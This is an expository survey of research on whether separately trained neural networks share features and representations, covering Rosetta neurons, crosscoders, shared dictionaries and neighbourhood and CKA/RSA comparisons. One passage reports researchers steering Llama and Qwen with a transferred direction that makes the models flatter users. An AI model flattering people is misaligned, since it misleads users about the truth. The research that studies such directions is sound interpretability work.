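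The researchers ran pairs of language models on the same set of about 10 million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text and code. Different models split text into different tokens, so they cut the text only where both models had a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activation within each piece. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model, passed them to a second model that encodes images, and compared the two models' neurons position by position.

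Next they correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as a Rosetta pair if each is the other's best match. In the earlier example with neurons A1, A2, B1 and B2, only A1 and B1 are a Rosetta pair. A2 correlates at 0.85 with B1 but is unmatched because B1 correlates more strongly with A1. An unmatched neuron can therefore be a near-duplicate of a matched one.

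The language models came from four families and had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction is about a fifth as large. Vision models of up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range, and so did a stricter count of neurons shared by three families.

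Two controls suggest that the matching method does not create this trend. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' inputs no longer corresponded, only 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no trend. But the number of matches also did not rise steadily with size in DINOv3, a family of vision models whose training adds constraints on the intermediate representations.

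The method is less reliable for very rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about ten times in the sample, so the method may by chance fail to match a neuron devoted to it with its true partner. For one pair of models, Dravid and colleagues varied the sample from a thousand to 100 million tokens and found that the set of matched neurons became more stable as the sample grew.

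### Why the shared fraction shrinks

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model of how a network divides its limited capacity. The model assumes that networks trained on similar data share one list of features, ranked by importance, which means how much each feature helps to reduce the training loss. Importance falls as a power of rank r,

w(r) = C·r^(−β), with β > 1,

and there are more features than neurons, so most features cannot have a neuron of their own.

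The isolation score s(r) measures how cleanly the best neuron for feature r picks out that feature. It is the neuron's variance from the feature divided by its variance from everything else, including some fixed noise. If the feature accounts for three quarters of the variance, s(r) is 3.

Isolation has diminishing returns. If signals are normally distributed, reading the best neuron reduces the uncertainty (variance) about a feature to 1/(1 + s) of its original value. Raising s from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty, but raising s from 9 to 10 only reduces it from 10% to 9.1% of the original. In the model, isolating feature r therefore has a value of w(r)·log(1 + s(r)). Isolation also uses up each neuron's limited variance, so the scores s(r) can add up to at most κN, where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant.

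At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. Otherwise the network could improve by moving some of the budget from one feature to another. A little more isolation for feature r is worth w(r)/(1 + s(r)), so 1 + s(r) must be proportional to w(r). This gives

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for ranks up to a cutoff r₀, and s(r) = 0 beyond it.

The scores up to the cutoff r₀ add up to roughly r₀^β/(β − 1). Setting this sum equal to the budget κN makes r₀ proportional to N^(1/β).

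Features beyond the cutoff appear only in mixtures, which differ between networks. If both networks isolate a feature with score s and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is s/(1 + s), which is 0.75 for s = 3 and 0.09 for s = 0.1. Requiring a minimum score for a match lowers the cutoff by a constant factor, so the number of shared neurons also grows as N^(1/β). The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β from 2 down to about 1.4.

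For example, take an exponent of 0.6 (β = 5/3), set κ to 1, and count a feature as shared if its score is at least 3:

| | 100,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the feature ranked 100 | 31 | 311 |
| Isolation of the feature ranked 1,000 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Isolation of the feature ranked 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared neurons | 345 | 1,365 |
| Other neurons | 99,655 | 998,635 |

Networks with ten times as many neurons share about four times as many of them, since 10^0.6 is about 4. The 1,000th-ranked feature has no clean neuron in the smaller networks, but its neurons in the larger ones correlate at 0.85. The least important feature shared by the larger networks is about a tenth as important as the least important one shared by the smaller networks. If importance depended only on frequency, the larger networks would share neurons for concepts about ten times rarer.

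The number of unshared neurons also grows tenfold, so the shared fraction falls from 0.35% to 0.14%. Whether agreement improves with scale therefore depends on the measure, since a researcher who followed particular concepts in the tail would see more of them become shared even as the fraction of matched neurons shrank.

In this model, the networks all represent the same features and differ only in how they mix the less important ones, so a concept may still be translatable when a neuron has no match. But the model assumes that the features are shared, and the match counts don't test that assumption. The exponents alone are weak support for the model, because any exponent below 1 fits some value of β, and Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β independently. Their simulation recovered the predicted growth, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial activations.

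### What the shared neurons respond to

The capacity model also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow while the others remain mixed, which is a stronger test of the model. Dravid and colleagues tested this in language models by measuring whether each neuron's output pointed towards a few tokens or was spread evenly over the vocabulary. In the three model families they report, the outputs of shared neurons became more concentrated with size, while the average concentration for the other neurons stayed near zero.

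For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that most activated a neuron. In larger models, it found such a feature for a larger fraction of the shared neurons and a smaller fraction of the others. Its descriptions had some predictive value. In a separate test, it identified with 79% accuracy which new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

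Dravid and colleagues also examined the 20 passages that activated each shared neuron most strongly. In larger Pythia models, more of these passages were code and mathematics, and fewer were general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so exposure to more code cannot explain the shift. Randomly chosen unshared neurons showed no such change, and the Qwen2.5 family gave similar results.

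Larger models share more neurons for specialised kinds of text, but this does not establish that they share more neurons for rarer concepts, because the specialised categories are not always the rarer ones. Code makes up 12% of the text and conversation only 4%, yet the shared neurons shifted towards code and away from conversation. The mathematics category, at 3%, comes from a single collection of short exercises. Code and exercises both have a rigid form that is easy to recognise, much like Arabic script. The researchers would have to look within each category to learn whether the shared neurons also respond to rarer concepts.

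A shared neuron can separate closely related categories. Dravid and colleagues took a shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript and used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.06 for random selection and 0.09 for an unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript. The unshared neuron scored low because it responded to web code more broadly, including PHP. However, a single chosen neuron is little evidence of how many shared neurons can make such fine distinctions.

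### How many networks learn each feature

With more than two networks, researchers can count how many of them have a given feature. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) trained 20 ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network saw a different random selection of 45,000 training images. The researchers defined a network's features as the 50 directions along which its last hidden layer varied most. They then grouped features from different networks if their activations correlated strongly, which left 680 distinct features.

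The 20 networks contributed 1,000 directions, so at least 360 of the 680 groups must contain only one direction, which means that more than half of the features appeared in a single network. Features found in more images tended to appear in more networks, so the two meanings of "rare" mentioned earlier, uncommon in the data and learned by few networks, often applied to the same features. Images on which the networks disagreed contained more of these infrequent features.

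Jiang and colleagues' counting method probably exaggerates the link between how often a feature appears and how many networks share it. They recorded a feature as present in an image if it was strong in any network that had it, so a feature found in 15 networks had 15 chances to be counted, compared with one chance for a feature found in a single network. Estimating frequency from one set of networks and sharing from another would remove this bias. The method also treats a feature as missing from any network where it falls outside the top 50 directions, even if the network still encodes it weakly.

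### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two networks. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Its encoder takes both networks' vectors for an input and produces a single activation fⱼ for each feature j. Each feature has a direction aⱼ in the first network and a direction bⱼ in the second. The decoder approximates the first network's vector as f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … and the second's as f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + ….

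This avoids having to match two separate dictionaries. Whether a feature counts as shared depends on the lengths of its two directions:

score = ½ · (1 + (|b| − |a|) / max(|a|, |b|)).

The score is 0.5 if the two directions have equal length. If the first direction has length 0, the feature contributes nothing to the first network and the score is 1. Lengths of 0.2 and 1 give a score of 0.9. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature shared if its score is between 0.4 and 0.6, and exclusive to one network if its score is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

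Minder and colleagues compared the language model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that many features classified as exclusive to one model were present in both. The cause was the usual sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can cause this error in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that one network uses. Suppose a feature always has activation 1 when present, and its direction in the second network has true length t. Training minimises (t − b)² + λb, where b is the learned length and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is b = t − λ/2, or 0 if t is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a direction of length 1 shrinks to 0.8, while one of length 0.15 disappears. The feature's frequency cancels out because both terms apply only when it is present. This error therefore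 affects features whose direction is short in one network, whether or not they are rare.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two exclusive features, or with a different combination of features in each network. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each network adds 2 to the sparsity penalty per unit of activation. Two exclusive features of length 1 add the same amount, so merging them would not lower the penalty. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each network, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

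To detect such errors, they calculated how well each exclusive feature's direction, once rescaled, could explain the other model's vectors. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had assigned only to the chat model failed this test. A crosscoder that kept only the strongest activations in each batch largely avoided both errors, because two features for one concept would take up two of the limited places. The check relies on the base and chat models having nearly the same coordinates, so researchers would have to translate the direction first if the networks were trained independently.

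### Crosscoders on independently trained networks

With unrelated networks, crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss features that only one network uses. A feature that both networks use reduces the error for both, so training favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated networks. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. They therefore designed a crosscoder that reserves some features for each network. It found more of the exclusive concepts, but usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive.

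Jiralerspong and Bricken then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely the model's answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The broad feature appeared in all three training runs, which used different random seeds, and the narrower ones appeared in two. When the researchers reserved fewer features for each network, they still found the broad feature but missed some of the narrower ones.

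This suggests that crosscoders find fine-grained features less reliably. But the sample is small, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, which is not obviously narrow, was also missing from one of the three runs.

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" describes the representation, not the concept. Llama can contain information about the Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they translated each feature's direction with a separately learned linear map and added it to the other model's activations. If both models' answers changed in the same way, the feature was not exclusive. Many of the features that a standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive failed this check.

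The shared part of the dictionary can also translate directions that are not in it. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, found the shared features most similar to it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter its users too. Even the closest single feature matched the original direction poorly, with a cosine similarity of 0.38, so combining several imperfect matches transferred a behaviour that one-to-one matching would have missed.

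In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) compared dictionary features by their effects. They trained separate dictionaries for three models that write reports on chest X-rays, then tested how individual features affected four kinds of error. Between models, the profiles of features that improved reports overlapped by 65–75%, and the profiles of features linked to errors overlapped by 41–58%. But these profiles describe whole groups of features over only four categories, so two models could have identical profiles without sharing any features.

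### How often exclusive features are active

If networks mostly encode rare concepts in their own ways, features exclusive to one network should be active less often than shared ones. The evidence is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues compared base models with fine-tuned versions and found that the features exclusive to either model were active more often than the shared ones.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models from scratch on the same billion tokens and compared them. One was a dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Features exclusive to the dense model were active less often than the shared features, while those exclusive to the mixture of experts were active more often.

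| Type of feature | Number | Activity compared with shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | – |
| Dense model only | 3,226 | less often |
| Mixture of experts only | 910 | more often |

These labels are less strict than the ones Minder and colleagues used. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature exclusive if its score is below 0.3 or above 0.7, so a feature can count as exclusive even if its direction in the other model is 60% as long.

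The evidence that a standard crosscoder finds too many shared features also has a problem. The two directions of most such features had a cosine similarity near zero, but independently trained networks have different coordinates, so even a perfectly shared feature would usually have a similarity near zero. The improved crosscoder forces a set of designated shared features to use the same direction in both models. A concept that the models encode in different directions does not fit such a feature well and may end up as two features, each exclusive to one model.

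The training objective alone could also link exclusivity to frequency. At equal strength, a feature exclusive to one network must be about twice as frequent as a shared feature to reduce the total error by the same amount. A crosscoder with limited capacity would therefore tend to keep common exclusive features and drop the rare ones, which are the ones of interest here. This could explain why Lindsey and colleagues found exclusive features to be more active, but not why the dense model's features had low activity.

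Closely related models seem to have few exclusive features of any kind. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on a teacher model and on a student model before and after it learned from that teacher. Two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features of their own, and a teacher that was a fine-tuned copy of the student had none. However, the threshold was high because the two versions of the student have nearly identical directions. A feature counted as the teacher's own only if its direction was more than about twice as long in the teacher as in the student, after adjusting for the models' widths.

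### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers can also train a dictionary to be shared from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all use the same list of features. On about half of the training steps, the four models jointly determine which features are active, and on the rest one randomly chosen model does. Training also requires each model's activations to reconstruct the vectors of the other three.

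The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. The researchers also measured how strongly a feature's activations correlated across models when each model selected its features alone. The correlation was 1.8 times as strong for features in the shared dictionary as for features from separate dictionaries that were matched afterwards. The models therefore have more in common than matching separate dictionaries shows.

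To measure how widely the models use a feature, Ognev and colleagues calculated

(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)² / (n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + n₄²),

where n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of tokens on which each model selects it. The result is 4 if all four use the feature equally often and 1 if only one uses it. If three models select it on 100 tokens each and the fourth on 20, the result is about 3.4. Most features were used almost equally by all four models. Part of this is built in, since the training objective rewards features that help to reconstruct every model.

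*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar dictionary trained on four language models. It worked at least as well on a fifth, OLMo, which was not used to train it. But the dictionary works on vectors that a learned adapter has already mapped into a common space, and the adapter may remove whatever is specific to one model.

Neither result provides much evidence about rare features, because they make up so little of the variance. The shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues falls 2.8 percentage points short of separate ones, so it could be missing many rare features. In an older method that they tested for comparison, only the frequently used features were most activated by the same tokens across models. Reporting how many models use each feature, broken down by feature frequency, would show whether their dictionary has the same weakness.

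## Whether networks agree on fine distinctions

Counts of shared neurons and features seldom show how finely two networks divide a category. Comparing neighbourhoods and distances tests this more directly, because researchers can use increasingly similar items and check whether both networks still arrange them in the same way. Most of this work grew out of the dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and much of it compares vision models with language models. These pairs never receive the same input, so they are a harder case than two networks that learned from similar data.

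### Why a denser comparison set is a finer test

An item's ten nearest neighbours depend on what else the comparison set contains. In a set of 1,024 varied photographs, the nearest neighbours of a sports car may be the other vehicles, so two networks can agree on them by telling vehicles from everything else. A set of a million photographs contains many sports cars, and the networks must then agree on which ten are most like the first.

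*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how agreement between networks can break down. When searching a large set for the closest match to a car, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model given the captions finds the same model of car in any pose. Both matches are sensible, but they don't overlap.

The test is finer when k/n is smaller, where n is the number of items in the set. With k = 10, a neighbourhood covers the closest 1% of 1,024 items but only 0.00007% of 15 million. Items also have more similar neighbours in a larger set. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 to a million items, the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model DINOv2, and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA.

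In their main experiment, Koepke and colleagues took the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions that Huh and colleagues had used and searched for each item's nearest neighbours in increasingly large sets. When they compared the 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million items. When they compared only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance, but most of the matches they inspected in the large sets were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

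When k instead grew with the set, so that a neighbourhood always covered the closest 1% of items, the overlap stayed about the same. Similarly, the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models appeared in the million-item set with k = n/100 but vanished with k = 10. The original evidence for convergence therefore concerns broad similarity.

A finer test might lower the overlap between any two networks, so the researchers also ran it on pairs that take the same kind of input. With k = 1, the overlap between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the set grew to a million items, and the overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which do not share a training recipe, had a lower overlap, but it was also fairly stable. None of these same-input pairs lost more than about half of its overlap,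 while the overlap between image and text networks fell about fiftyfold.

The drop also appeared with layers chosen anew at each set size, with larger models or other model families, and with more detailed captions. Text–video and text–audio pairs showed the same drop in sets of up to 100,000 items. The evidence on language models is weaker. The density test included only two, which are closely related, so it doesn't show how well language models from different developers agree in a dense set.

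### What captions leave out

Some of the image–text disagreement must come from the captions. If a caption doesn't mention a car's pose, no language model can use it to group cars by pose. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini write longer and longer descriptions of the same images. Agreement rose until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then stopped improving, although the longest had about 500. They conclude that most of the remaining gap exists because both kinds of network encode fine detail but organise it differently. The plateau is reasonable evidence for this, but it could also occur if the extra sentences still leave out the textures and shapes that the vision model relies on.

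Overlap also falls when several images fit one caption. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption and added the images one at a time. An image's nearest neighbours were increasingly the other images for its own caption, while the caption's neighbours were still other captions. Overlap with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but two measures based on all pairwise similarities hardly changed. Overlap can therefore fall tenfold while the two networks' overall arrangements agree about as well as before. Any large collection contains many pictures that would fit the same caption, so this effect probably accounts for part of the drop in the 15-million-item set. The results for same-modality pairs don't rule this out, because both networks in such a pair receive identical inputs.

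Models trained on images and captions together are a useful reference for judging these scores. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the overlap for CLIP, which is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the overlap was 0.32 on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and 0.29 on DOCCI, which has long, detailed captions. The best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on both. A newer joint model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, reached 0.41 on COCO and 0.45 on DOCCI, and pairs of networks of the same modality reached about 0.5. CLIP is a standard tool for finding the image that fits a caption, so an overlap of 0.3 is compatible with useful translation.

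Herbst and colleagues also found that good captions restore the link between ability and alignment, which Koepke and colleagues had found to level off for recent language models. Across 21 language models, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated at 0.66 with alignment to a vision model on DOCCI, compared with 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. But these comparisons again used the closest 1% of items, so they don't measure agreement on fine distinctions.

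### What RSA and CKA weight

CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) were the two measures that stayed stable when the researchers added images. Both use all pairs of items, but they weight fine structure very differently.

To compare two networks by RSA, a researcher computes the distance between every pair of items in each network, ranks the pairs from closest to farthest, and correlates the two rankings. Suppose two networks encode two dogs and two vehicles:

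| Pair | Distance in network A | Distance in network B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrier, spaniel | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| van, lorry | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |
| terrier, van | 0.80 | 0.86 | 3 | 6 |
| terrier, lorry | 0.82 | 0.84 | 4 | 5 |
| spaniel, van | 0.84 | 0.82 | 5 | 4 |
| spaniel, lorry | 0.86 | 0.80 | 6 | 3 |

Both networks group the dogs together and the vehicles together, and they differ only in small details. The correlation between their distances is 0.98, but the representational similarity analysis (RSA) score, which correlates the ranks of those distances, is only 0.37. Because RSA uses ranks, swapping distances of 0.80 and 0.82 affects the score as much as an equal change in rank between very different distances. Low-variance directions therefore have a large influence on the score, since they determine the order of nearly equal distances.

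The formula for CKA shows why, as mentioned earlier, it is so insensitive to low-variance directions. Let λᵢ be the variance along the first network's i-th principal component, and let uᵢ be the list of the items' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for the second network. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

For example, suppose each network has one component with variance 10 and twenty with variance 1. If the two networks share only the large component, CKA is 100/(100 + 20) = 0.83, even though two thirds of each network's variance is unrelated to the other's. Two networks that agree on the broad layout but not on the details should therefore have a high CKA and a low RSA.

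### Agreement within and between categories

Koepke and colleagues looked for this pattern in the validation images of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. They compared DINOv2, given the images, with 12 language models, given Gemini's descriptions. They used the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. They also computed RSA within each class, which tests whether two networks agree on, say, which terriers look most alike. Finally, they computed RSA on the average vectors of the classes.

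| Measure | Image–text agreement as a share of the vision–vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA, all images | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, within classes | 77–85% |
| RSA, class averages | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

Six language models from different families agreed with each other far more closely, ordering the descriptions within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The descriptions therefore contain fine differences between images of the same class. However, all six models processed the same long descriptions, so some of their agreement may come from wording or length rather than from what the images show.

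Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the detail within them differently. The gap between CKA and RSA supports this, but the within-class result doesn't fit it well. If the models disagreed mainly about distinctions within a category, within-class agreement should be far below agreement on the class averages. Instead the two are about equal, with within-class agreement at 77–85% of the ceiling and agreement on the class averages at 84%.

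The lowest figure, 51–58%, comes from comparing all the images at once. The sample had 15 images from each of 1,000 classes, so 99.9% of the pairs in this comparison join images from different classes. The networks therefore disagree mostly about how far a particular terrier is from a particular lorry, compared with other such pairs. This is a difference in fine structure, but not a failure to tell similar things apart. Averaging the images in each class removes much of the disagreement, so it probably stems from details of single images, such as background and lighting. For example, a photograph of a terrier on a motorway might lie unusually close to lorries in a vision model but not in a language model.

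The within-class percentage also depends on its ceiling, which is the agreement between two vision models. If the vision models agree less within classes than between classes, a modest image–text correlation can be a large share of the within-class ceiling. The percentages alone cannot show that image–text agreement is equally strong within and between classes.

A further experiment shows that the disagreement is in the low-variance directions. The researchers reduced DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA to their top few principal components and recomputed RSA, which was highest, at 0.75, with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA fell by only 0.01, because the top three components account for 80% of its weight but only about 30% of the variance. In the vision–vision and language–language comparisons, RSA fell by at most 0.02.

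Koepke and colleagues argue that the remaining components are not noise, because each network's reduced vectors grow more similar to its full vectors as components are added back. That would happen even if the components were pure noise, since adding them all back reproduces the full vectors. The same-modality comparisons are better evidence, because independent noise in the low-variance directions would also have reduced agreement between two vision models, and that agreement did not fall.

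Three components are too few to preserve neighbourhoods. Herbst and colleagues found that image–text overlap collapsed under very strong compression but survived when they reduced the language models' vectors, which had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, to about 100 dimensions. Keeping 40% of the variance was enough for the Wikipedia captions. The detailed DOCCI captions required more, as expected if their extra detail lies in low-variance directions that both networks partly share.

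### Rival accounts of what converges

Koepke and colleagues hold that networks of different modalities share coarse structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concludes nearly the opposite, that local neighbourhoods converge and global structure does not. It notes that similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. One such score, CKA, grows for random vectors with the ratio of dimensions to items, which reached 8 in the models the paper examined. Studies that report the best score over all pairs of layers also give deeper networks more chances of a high score.

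To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the items of one network many times, so that images no longer went with their own captions, and set a threshold τ at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If the raw score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ); otherwise it is zero. For example, a raw CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Across 204 vision–language pairs, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between ability and neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85.

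CKA can also mislead for other reasons. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports that CKA between the middle layers of two language models fell from about 0.81 before training to about 0.01 after, while neighbourhood overlap rose from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. The paper attributes the low CKA to a few very large activations in the trained models. The high CKA before training may also reflect the small sample of 24 concept pairs.

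Even with calibration, neighbourhood overlap does not test fine distinctions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used 1,024 items and k = 10, and Koepke and colleagues point out that the closest 1% of such a varied set is still a coarse neighbourhood. They are right about this, because most of the agreement disappeared when they applied the same measure to a million items. "Local" in the calibration study means something closer to "in the same broad category".

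*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that local versus global is the wrong contrast. Neighbourhood overlap records only which items are neighbours, while CKA also depends on the sizes of similarities, so comparing them changes both the scale and whether sizes count. The paper tests a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances, which is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The share of common links grew with model size, much as neighbourhood overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the same 204 pairs.

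When all distances differ, the spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. At most two items can share such a link, so these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree therefore reflects much local structure, and a close correlation with neighbourhood overlap is unsurprising.

You and colleagues then required the distances to agree too. After putting both networks on a common scale, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

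exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two networks and τ here sets the tolerance.

| Tolerance τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbourhood agreement kept | Spanning-tree agreement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

They conclude that relations converge much more than distances do. Stricter tolerances also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more. But the distances seem to agree fairly well. If the mismatches averaged about 17%, with many small ones and a few large ones (an exponential distribution of the log ratio), 86%, 38% and 6% of the agreement would remain, almost exactly as observed for neighbourhoods. A 17% mismatch is enough to reorder items at nearly equal distances, but it does not make the geometry different. This study also used only 1,024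 items, so its "relations" are as coarse as those in the calibration study.

Part of the difficulty is that neighbourhood overlap is all or nothing, since a neighbour that slips from tenth place to eleventh no longer counts. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses a more gradual measure of how highly one network's nearest neighbours rank in the other network. In a dense set, it could show whether a missing neighbour has dropped to 20th place or to 200,000th.

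### Language models compared with each other

Fine distinctions seem to get lost between language models too, not only between images and text. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found little agreement among 16 language models on which sentences are closest to each other. They ranked all pairs of 10,000 web sentences by distance in each model, then correlated the ranks using only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models. With k = 50, the correlation was about 0.10. It rose to 0.31 with k = 2,000 and to 0.53 over all pairs.

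This is the best evidence that language models disagree on fine distinctions, but several features of the experiment lower the agreement score. The panel mixes recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with GPT-2 and older BERT-style models, which learn to fill in missing words. Wu and Khosla took each model's representations from its second-to-last layer, while Koepke and colleagues looked for the best pair of layers. Herbst and colleagues found that final layers never gave the highest agreement and sometimes gave much less. The distances among close pairs also differ little, so the same amount of noise changes their order more than the order of all pairs.

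Wu and Khosla got a very different result when they defined closeness by meaning or grammar instead of distance. For each of five kinds of similarity, they had a language model write 150 groups of 50 sentences, then computed RSA within each group.

| What the sentences in a group share | Average RSA within groups |
|---|---|
| The same task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| The same meaning | 0.50 |
| The same context in a discourse | 0.46 |
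| The same relation between different people or things | 0.44 |
| The same grammatical form | 0.33 |
| For comparison: unrelated sentences | 0.48 |

Models agreed about as well on 50 paraphrases of one sentence as on 150 unrelated sentences. This resembles the ImageNet result, where agreement within classes was about as good as between classes, relative to the ceiling. In both cases, items in one category are spread out enough in each network for their order to be stable, whereas a network's closest pairs are nearly tied. But paraphrases differ mainly in wording and style, so high agreement on them does not show that models agree on subtle differences in meaning.

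Wu and Khosla tested particular distinctions by altering the sentences they gave to the second of two models. They correlated the first model's distances among the original sentences with the second model's distances between original and altered sentences. The correlation falls if an alteration moves a sentence to a different part of the second model's space.

Changes of logical scope, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", had by far the largest effect, lowering the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference, and neither did reversing the order of two sentences or changing how clauses fit together.

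The drop for logical scope means that the geometry the models share depends on negation, so a sentence with the opposite meaning no longer fits it. It doesn't mean that the models disagree about negation. Some of the drop may come from vocabulary, since the words change in the bicycle sentences but not in the president and doctor sentences. But the effect grew through the middle layers, which suggests that it involves more than vocabulary.

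The small effect of swapping roles is harder to interpret. The swap barely moves a sentence relative to the others, so the overall score would look the same whether or not the two models agreed on who advised whom. To test for agreement, researchers would have to translate both versions and check that each lands closer to its own counterpart than to the other's, as with the willow warbler and the chiffchaff.

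Some of the agreement is unrelated to meaning. When both models received lists of made-up words, their RSA was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words and about 0.48 for sentences with one made-up word. Models therefore share some structure based on spelling or length, which can raise agreement scores for any set of texts.

### Which pairs of networks lose fine distinctions

Translation between text models can be exact despite a low score for close neighbours. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, learned rotations between separately trained models without any anchor pairs. They translated each test item and ranked all candidates in the other space by closeness to the translation. For ten pairings of five text-embedding models, the correct text had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.2 among 8,192 candidates. For 21 pairings of a vision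 model with a language model, an average of 15.4% of the candidates were closer than the correct one, compared with 0.06% for CLIP.

The text result is strong evidence that these models share enough detail to tell individual passages apart, though they may rank a passage's neighbours differently. Embedding models learn to place texts by meaning, so they may agree more than the mixed panel of Wu and Khosla. The candidates also weren't chosen to be near-duplicates, and passages that differ only in one name or number would be a harder test.

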